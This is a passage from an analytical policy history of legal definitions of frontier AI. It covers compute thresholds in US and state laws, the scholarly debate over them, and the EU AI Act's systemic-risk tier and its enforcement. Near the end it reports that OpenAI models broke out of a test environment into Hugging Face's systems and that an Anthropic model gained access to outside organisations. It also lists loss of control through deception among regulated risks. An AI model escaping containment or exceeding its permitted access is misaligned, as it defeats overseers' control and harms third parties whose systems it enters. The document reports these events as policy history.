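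It is unclear who chose the number. The order gives no source for it, and the record of RAND's role covers provisions but not the figure. The white paper is the obvious candidate, since it used the same figure for the same purpose a few months earlier. But the evidence of borrowing is weaker than for the British definition of frontier AI, which matches a GovAI blog post word for word. Two groups looking for a round power of ten just above GPT-4's training compute could have arrived at 10^26 independently.

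### The figure in law

Other governments and other branches of government then used the same number. Most of the texts below attach different duties to it, and several add a cost or revenue test.

| Measure | Figure (FLOP) | Added cost or revenue test | What it triggers | Who may change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the federal government | Department of Commerce |
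| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | None | A presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may contest | European Commission |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed September 2024) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Over $100 million in compute; over $10 million for fine-tuning | A written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | A state agency from 2027; only the legislature for the dollar amounts |
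| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 (withdrawn that May) | 10^26, for unpublished model weights | None | An export licence for the weights | Department of Commerce |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the strictest duties | Transparency reports; a published safety framework from large developers | Legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
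| New York RAISE Act, as first signed, December 2025 | 10^26, plus some models distilled from a covered one | Over $100 million in compute; a lower sum for distilled models | A safety protocol and incident reports | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, after the March 2026 amendments | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework and incident reports | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | A safety framework and incident reports | Legislature |

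The draft federal Great American AI Act uses the same definition as California and Illinois, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. The three states also impose similar duties, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

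Across the American texts, legislators kept nearly the same compute threshold to define which models were of concern, but changed the remedy attached to it. The threshold first triggered reporting to the federal government, then export controls on models, and later a requirement in California to publish a safety plan. None of the state laws adopted the separate threshold for biological models, although it was more directly connected to a specific harm than the general one.

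California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, changed substantially in scope while its compute threshold stayed the same. The version that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on that amount in 2024. The second test would have caught future models that reached the same ability with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced this test with a requirement that the training run also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the amendment reversed the direction of the safeguard, from guarding against missing capable models to guarding against including cheap ones.

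The cost test made no difference at first. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1.40 an hour, the same training run would cost about $98 million and the law would no longer apply to it, even though the model and its dangers would be the same.

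### Why legislators copy it

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, using criteria reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department must consider whether people can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover them. It should also aim for tests that are simple and that someone other than the developer can verify. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities usually needs a finished model, trained evaluators and some agreement about what counts as dangerous.

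The definition of "frontier developer" on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to qualify. A company can therefore come under the law before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin before training, which a compute threshold makes possible.

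Thresholds also exempt small firms, which makes laws that use them easier to pass. In 2023 a compute threshold alone exempted most small firms, because few organisations could pay for 10^26 operations. Legislators later added revenue tests. During the debate on SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to the definition of a large developer to spare smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. According to the National Law Review, the law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but applies the most demanding duties only to large developers.

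The last advantage of a compute threshold is that a legislature can copy the number without setting up an institution to go with it. A capability test would need an agency to write it, and US agencies usually work slowly. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates from several federal agencies that a new rule takes between six months and more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration puts its own average at three and a half years. Congress can give an agency more freedom, as it did when it let the Environmental Protection Agency's administrator add organisms to the legal definition of a "pest". But a broad delegation of power over AI would invite lawsuits claiming that the agency had decided a question of major economic importance without clear permission from Congress, a risk that a number in the statute avoids.

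A threshold written into law also becomes hard to change. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation from 2027, according to a summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a related power to adjust which developers the law covered. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that later amendments removed this power and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Changing the threshold will still require the legislature to pass a law.

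Separate proposals could make the compute threshold less important in California. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) announced recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2023 white paper, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

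### Where compute and capability come apart

Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and what it can do as a proxy for the harm it might cause. The link between compute and capability has weakened in several ways since 2023.

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In a 2024 study of language models, a team that included several Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a developer in January 2026 could have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using only 10^25. The estimate is uncertain. The plausible range for each halving is five to 14 months, which means the tenfold fall could take anywhere from about a year and a half to almost four years. At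 any rate in that range, models below a fixed threshold would come to match models that were once above it within the life of an ordinary statute.

Distillation can do the same thing much faster for an individual model, as DeepSeek's example shows. Maldonado adds quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits, and pruning, which removes the parameters that matter least. Both produce a smaller or cheaper model from an existing one. New York was the only state to address distillation directly. Its RAISE Act, as first signed, covered models distilled from a frontier model above a certain cost. The March 2026 amendments removed this clause along with the old cost test to bring the law into line with California's, although the clause addressed a known gap.

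Reasoning models create a further difficulty because they often do better when they use more compute to answer. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens before each answer uses about 6.5 × 10^14 operations, which an H100 could in principle perform in under a second. A user can also have the model try a thousand times and keep the best result. None of this counts towards training compute, so the same model, with the same legal status, can be much more capable for a user who pays for more processing. California's law does count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces much of this reasoning ability, but it cannot count the compute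 customers use afterwards.

Although these changes let some capable models stay below the threshold, growth in computing is pushing more and more models above it. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10^26 FLOP. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites Epoch AI's most recent counts of at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and only a handful above 10^26. Maldonado and Sexton report that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and 239 by 2030, with another 118 between the European and American thresholds.

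These projections assume that developers keep spending more on training, and their totals include models that will be several years old by 2030. Still, it is hard to dispute that the number of models above the thresholds will grow. The American threshold, which in 2023 described the next generation of models, may cover a few hundred by the end of the decade, many of them unremarkable for their time.

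A threshold that rose with the largest training run would keep the number of regulated models small. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 for each year from 2025 to 2028. But a moving threshold has the same weakness as defining "frontier" by rank, because a dangerous model would stop being regulated once other models used far more compute.

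### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at GovAI, offered the most careful defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted most of the technical objections but argued that regulators need an easy way to decide which of many thousands of models deserve a closer look, and that compute was the best available. Compute correlates with capability. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and both they and outsiders can measure it. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts most firms.

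Heim and Koessler argued that crossing the compute threshold should lead only to notification and to tests of what the model can do. The results of those tests, not the amount of compute, should determine which safety measures the developer has to take. They also advised regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other metrics as the technology changed.

Used this way, the filter can sometimes be wrong without much harm. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to file a notice and run some tests. The burden is much greater if the model has to meet every safety requirement because of its size. The laws vary in how closely they follow the advice. Biden's order followed it quite closely, because crossing the threshold led mainly to reporting requirements. The EU allows a developer to argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and lets the Commission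 designate a model below the threshold. California and New York provide neither route, as Sexton notes about the second. In those states, coverage depends only on the number of operations and the developer's revenue.

The value of Heim and Koessler's filter also depends on which models it misses, because nobody examines those, whereas a false alarm does little harm. Efficiency gains and distillation can put capable models below the threshold, so they are a more serious problem for the argument than the growing number of models above it, which a regulator with enough staff could handle.

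Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, co-wrote the 2023 white paper that had suggested 10^26 as an example, along with 23 others. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the thresholds then in force were shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and policymakers had chosen 10^25 and 10^26 without showing that anything in particular happened at those levels.

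Part of Hooker's evidence was that small models keep overtaking large ones. Falcon 180B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters, and within a year the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed it. But training compute also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the institute used about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula above Llama took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, even though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The comparison still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

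Hooker also questioned how reliably training compute could be measured. A rule has to say whether the total includes failed experiments, compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the training of a larger model whose output was used to train a smaller one. Each choice gives developers some room to stay below the threshold. She recommended that governments specify which risks they are concerned about and stop relying on a fixed threshold. If they kept a compute threshold, she recommended adjusting it to the distribution of models trained each year and combining it with direct measures of risk in an index.

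Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less than their papers' titles suggest. Both papers oppose letting a fixed compute figure decide how a government treats a model, but they differ over whether a crude filter is better than none while other tests mature. Heim and Koessler have the stronger position on the options available in 2024, because no test of dangerous capabilities was ready for a statute to adopt. Hooker was right about how legislators would use a number, since most of the American measures that followed wrote 10^26 into their text and used it to determine which models the duties covered.

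This bears on whether safety researchers have acted as an epistemic community, whose members care most about the causal claim, or as an instrument constituency, whose members are attached to a tool. Heim and Koessler published the tool's defects while defending it, and a researcher who co-wrote the white paper rejected the tool within a year. This is some evidence that they have acted as an epistemic community. Legislators, however, had their own reasons to keep the tool, so it outlasted the researchers' conditions for using it.

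### Regulating developers

Other critics wanted to draw the boundary around companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that duties should depend on features of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, with a billion dollars as an illustrative threshold. They argued that many risks come from how a company works as a whole. A rule that applies to a single training run deals poorly with a developer that uses a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or that fails to protect research secrets that would let others build one.

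A company's spending is also harder to manipulate than the compute total of a single model. A company can split training into stages or distil a model to stay below a compute threshold, but it can't easily hide a billion dollars of spending on chips and salaries from its auditors. A spending test also remains useful when algorithms improve, because the leading firms tend to spend the savings on more ambitious models.

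Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model, or downloads one and removes its safeguards. It therefore suits people who think the danger will appear first at a few very large developers much better than people worried about proliferation.

SB 53 already combines the two approaches, with a compute threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the company. Revenue is an odd test because a well-funded company may have none. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a model well above 10^26 operations and still avoid California's strictest duties, although almost any test based on spending would cover it.

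### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 the debate turned to a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. This was the line set in a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October, and the investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, objected on social media the next day. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), from 24/7 Wall St., reproduces part of his post. Sacks asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

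Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models now take around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. The available figures give his argument some support. At $2 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. By Epoch AI's count, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP more than a year before Sacks's remarks.

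How strict the same figure is in terms of capability depends on how fast training has become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months, a developer in October 2026 needed only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Anthropic's line would then be looser than the one in Biden's order. At the slowest rate in the estimated range, the developer would have needed about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's line would be somewhat stricter.

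Sacks thus uses "frontier" in a different sense from Anthropic's draft. If the law is meant to cover the leading companies, the threshold has to rise with the size of their training runs, and 10^25 is far too low. A threshold meant to capture models above a certain level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. In 2023 one figure could serve both purposes because only the largest models seemed likely to be dangerous. Three years later, the choice depends on whether models at the old 10^26 level have turned out to be dangerous, which can't be determined by counting operations. Sacks has a good case for a higher threshold if they have proved safe. Otherwise, the burden on startups is a consequence of regulating the right models.

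Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the same draft as too weak, largely over other provisions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, because it set no standards for the evaluators who would check companies' models and made a dangerous model very hard to block. Hashim also objected that the draft would never let the Department of Commerce set standards for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. Anthropic promised changes, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the wording it agreed to rewrite was the part that would override state laws.

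## "Systemic risk" as a legal category in the EU AI Act

The 10^25 FLOP threshold that Sacks attacked has been part of EU law since 2024. It helps define the category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose developers must test for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not include this category in the AI Act it proposed in April 2021.

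The proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and imposed almost none on uses such as spam filtering. Foundation models were hard to classify this way because they have no single purpose. A bank that adapted one for a high-risk use would have had to meet the requirements, although the company that trained the model knew far more about its flaws.

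### The gap before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, pointed out the omission in August 2021, during the Commission's public consultation. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that other respondents did the same. Risto Uuk heads FLI's European policy work and helped shape the provisions that eventually filled the gap. In Kingdon's terms, only the policy stream was active, because specialists had found a fault in the draft but few voters or ministers had used a general-purpose model.

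The draft then went to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate under a presidency that changes every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency added the first article on general-purpose AI. Uuk describes this as the earliest hint that such systems might need their own treatment, but the article was largely an exemption. A general-purpose system would not fall under the law just because it was put on the market, and responsibility would fall on whoever gave it a regulated purpose. This too was a change in the policy stream alone. Officials now recognised general-purpose AI as a separate category, but they attributed any harm to the businesses that applied it.

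The French presidency reversed this in the first half of 2022. Its June text applied some of the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems, and a developer could avoid them only by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, compares the successive drafts with company position papers and records of lobbying meetings.

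This proposal set the politics stream moving for the first time. Google told the Commission that the requirements were impractical and sometimes impossible to meet. Microsoft and 22 other companies and research bodies asked the Council to drop the separate section on general-purpose AI. The Biden administration argued in an informal paper that developers had little control over how customers used their systems, a year before it imposed its own reporting duties on developers. They all told the same causal story, in which harm came from the application and the developer could not foresee it.

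The Czech presidency settled the dispute by keeping general-purpose AI in the law but leaving the Commission to decide later, in a separate act, what developers would have to do. Ministers adopted this as part of the Council's negotiating position, its "general approach", on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and Parliament's answer

ChatGPT was the focusing event that changed the problem stream. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) repeats an estimate that the service had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In February the European Parliament's lead negotiators suggested treating programs that write text without human supervision as high-risk. In March FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and at the end of the month Italy's data-protection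 authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Wang found records of 67 lobbying meetings on the Act in March, more than in any other month. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but withdrew the remark two days later.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It proposed requiring developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, control the quality of their data, and document their models. The policy stream had produced a full proposal when the public mood favoured one. Parliament addressed a much broader range of harms than "Frontier AI Regulation", which appeared three weeks later, and its proposal covered modest foundation models as well as the most powerful.

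### November 2023

The last stage was a trilogue, a negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. European elections were due in June 2024, so the negotiators had until about the end of 2023 to agree. This was what Herweg and colleagues call a decision window. General-purpose AI was already on the agenda, but the negotiators still had to secure enough votes.

By then most large American companies had moved from asking for no rules to arguing about whom the rules should cover. In October Microsoft proposed a compute threshold to separate ordinary foundation models from "advanced" ones. The Spanish presidency suggested its own upper tier.

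The strongest resistance now came from Europe. On 9 November officials from France, Germany and Italy told a Council working group that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and ten days later the three governments proposed that companies apply a code of conduct to themselves instead. This change in the politics stream left the whole Act in doubt for a few weeks, as Parliament threatened to walk away from a law without binding rules for foundation models.

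Wang's thesis is mainly about why the three governments did this. Wang reconstructs events from June 2022 to December 2023 and tests three explanations for why small European firms succeeded where American giants had failed. The first is that the small firms had privileged access at home. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in April 2023, had Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, as its lobbyist and part-owner. Its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had 12 meetings with members of the federal government between June and November. Wang rejects the second explanation, that the small firms used different arguments or tactics, because both groups warned that regulation would damage European competitiveness and combined private meetings with public threats. Wang finds some support for the third, that officials trusted European firms more, but the evidence is indirect, mostly ministers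 repeating the firms' points in public.

The timing fits the first explanation, and the contact between firms and ministers is well documented. But the thesis includes no interviews with the people who changed the French or German position, and both governments had industrial reasons to protect a national AI company whether or not it lobbied them. Wang also overstates how much the firms won by presenting the final deal as a retreat to weak regulation. The deal contained binding duties for the most advanced models, even though France, Germany and Italy had opposed such duties in November.

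Negotiators resolved the dispute with a compute threshold. In a compromise text of 20 November, three weeks after Biden signed his order, the Commission proposed binding duties only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Negotiators lowered the figure to 10^25 in the final round and reached agreement late on 8 December. No model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released reached even the lower figure, but GPT-4 did. Parliament got binding rules for the most powerful models, and the European firms would not have to follow them yet. The text also replaced Parliament's term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

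### Foresight or panic

Uuk tells this history to answer critics who say ChatGPT took European lawmakers by surprise. In his account, specialists saw the problem in 2021, the Council worked on it through 2022, and ChatGPT only made it impossible for politicians to ignore.

In a September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, recalled "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", fed by FLI's open letter and by a speech in which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned of human extinction. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which draws on the interview, says that negotiators added a new section to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate one because they wanted to have something to show before their terms ended.

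Both men have a stake in the matter, since Uuk's organisation lobbied for the new section and Mazzini wrote the structure it disrupted. The dates support Uuk's account of the problem and Mazzini's account of the definition. The Council was arguing over developers' duties months before ChatGPT was released, but the French text of 2022 treated general-purpose systems as a kind of high-risk product. A separate tier for the most capable models, with a compute threshold and the name "systemic risk", took shape only between October and December 2023. FLI appears in both accounts, as the body that noticed the gap early and as one of those who later raised the alarm, which fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur.

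### What "systemic" came to mean

Before the AI Act, EU law already used the term "systemic risk" in two other fields. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for disruptions of the financial system that could spread through the links between institutions and damage the wider economy. The Digital Services Act of 2022 then applied the idea to online platforms and search engines, where the danger comes from the size of the audience. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health.

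Some writers on AI used the phrase in a similar way. Gstrein and colleagues describe a 2023 report by Maham and Küspert that divided the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. Its systemic risks were the concentration of too much power in a few companies, disruption to society and people's opinions becoming more alike. It classed help with a cyberattack as misuse.

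The Act moved the source of the danger into the model. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is very close to the British government's definition of frontier AI for the Bletchley summit, which dates from a few weeks before the deal. Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in three steps:

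- The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a harm that a weaker model could cause just as easily does not count.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

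The first step comes from the debate about frontier AI, while the second keeps something of the platform law and of Parliament's broad list of harms. The two can conflict, because a model can entrench discrimination in hiring across a continent without being especially advanced, and it is hard to say whether such a harm is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's explanation, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists discrimination and disinformation at scale as possible systemic risks, alongside weapons and loss of control. It adds that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, or through the software that others build around them.

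Public discussion was broader still. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used computer analysis and close reading to study how talk of AI risk in EU policy documents and media articles shifted around the popular success of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. The main themes were cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and what happens when risks occur at scale. Cybersecurity and scale have a place in the Act's definition, but Europe's shortage of computing power does not, although concern about it resembles the worry about dependence on foreign technology that helped Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

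### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's official text of *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable tests and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because testing is hard, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities until its developer shows otherwise.

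*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. If a company repeated Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP about a quarter of the way through, after about 4.1 trillion of its 15.6 trillion tokens. But the company would know the total compute when it planned the run, so it would normally have to notify the Commission before the model reached the threshold.

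With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Since the definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, the natural argument is that the model performs well below the leading models despite its training compute. The developer must supply the evidence, and the model stays in the category if the Commission finds that evidence too weak.

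The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on tests of capability and autonomy, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end-users. A model is presumed to have high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a small distilled model that matched a much larger one. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months.

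The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure, the other thresholds and the annex without a new law, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The European figure is therefore easier to change than the American ones.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk, whether or not the models are open-source. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

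### From a broad definition to four risks

The Act leaves it to a code of practice to specify which systemic risks to test for and how. Companies may sign the code as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, organised the drafting. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, according to Uuk, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025.

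The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair the work and write the text. Nine were responsible for the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. These nine included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of "Frontier AI Regulation". Safety researchers had a more direct role in writing this text than in writing any earlier law or official text discussed here.

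The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The final version no longer lists two of them, large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research, as separate risks. The remaining four closely match the examples of dangerous capabilities in the July 2023 white paper.

| Harm | "Frontier AI Regulation", 2023 | AI Act, Recital 110, 2024 | Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
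| Weapons | Helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon | Lower barriers to making weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Cyberattack | Catastrophic cyberattacks | Offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber offence |
| Influence | Personalised disinformation | Disinformation | Harmful manipulation |
| Control | Escaping human control through deception | Unintended loss of control; self-replication | Loss of control |
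| Discrimination | Not among the examples | Harmful bias and discrimination | Not among the four |

The match shows that safety researchers' account of the harm prevailed, but it does not prove that one text was the source of the other, because lists like this were common among those researchers by 2023. The year before the Code appeared, Uuk and several colleagues reviewed 86 papers and sorted the systemic risks of general-purpose AI into 13 categories, including environmental harm and structural discrimination. The Code's narrower list favoured harms that a laboratory can test for in a single model, whereas discrimination depends much more on who uses the model and for what.

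Signatories must treat only the four risks as systemic in every case, but they still have to look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it spoke of cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Some observers suspect that effective altruism is setting the priorities, a possibility MLex raises in the title of *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* The movement gives great weight to humanity's long-term future and has supported much AI safety research.

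More than twenty companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought binding rules two years earlier, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties.

### What the omnibus left alone

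In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. On the day of the proposal, Euronews (2025) reported that companies using AI to assess CVs, exams or loan applications would have until December 2027 to comply. The AI part of the package became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The final version of the omnibus moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices to August 2028. It also banned two more practices, generating sexual images of people without their consent and generating child sexual abuse material. The rules for general-purpose models, including the duties on systemic risk, kept their timetable, as the National Law Review notes. Article 51 is unchanged in the official amended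 text, and the threshold is still 10^25. The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Governments therefore postponed the part of the law that the Commission designed in 2021 and kept the part that negotiators added at the end. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant, counts 472 uses of "high-risk" in the Act and 80 of "systemic risk", a rough guide to how much of the law deals with each.

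This is good evidence that the definition lasts, but there were also practical reasons to leave it alone. Companies had been under the general-purpose rules since August 2025 and had a finished Code to follow, whereas the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Enforcement of the high-risk rules also depends on 27 national governments. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that by March 2026 only eight of them had told the Commission which authority would act as the contact point. The general-purpose rules need only the AI Office to enforce them, and they affect a few large companies, most of them foreign.

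### The first enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The scientific panel that can propose models for designation has 60 members. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names the panel's chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asked in 2023 for proof that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI".

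The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Meanwhile, events had made one of the four risks more concrete. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an earlier incident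 in May (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told the companies "to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It is a product-safety law whose duties apply to models that companies place on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models. The Commission replies that the duties run from the start of a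 model's large training run until its retirement.

Article 52 supports the Commission's view that the Act covers models before their release. It requires developers to give notice as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, often before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply until release. However, the exclusion for research is just as clear, and nobody has yet tested either reading in court. If the narrower reading prevails, the Act will require developers to guard against loss of control only in models they have decided to put on the market.

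## The AI summits and the British government's change of emphasis

While EU negotiators argued over rules for foundation models in the autumn of 2023, the British government was preparing a summit on the most advanced of these models. Britain was not drafting an AI law and did not want one. On 1 and 2 November, representatives of 28 countries and the EU met company executives and researchers at Bletchley Park, and the governments agreed on a joint description of the problem.

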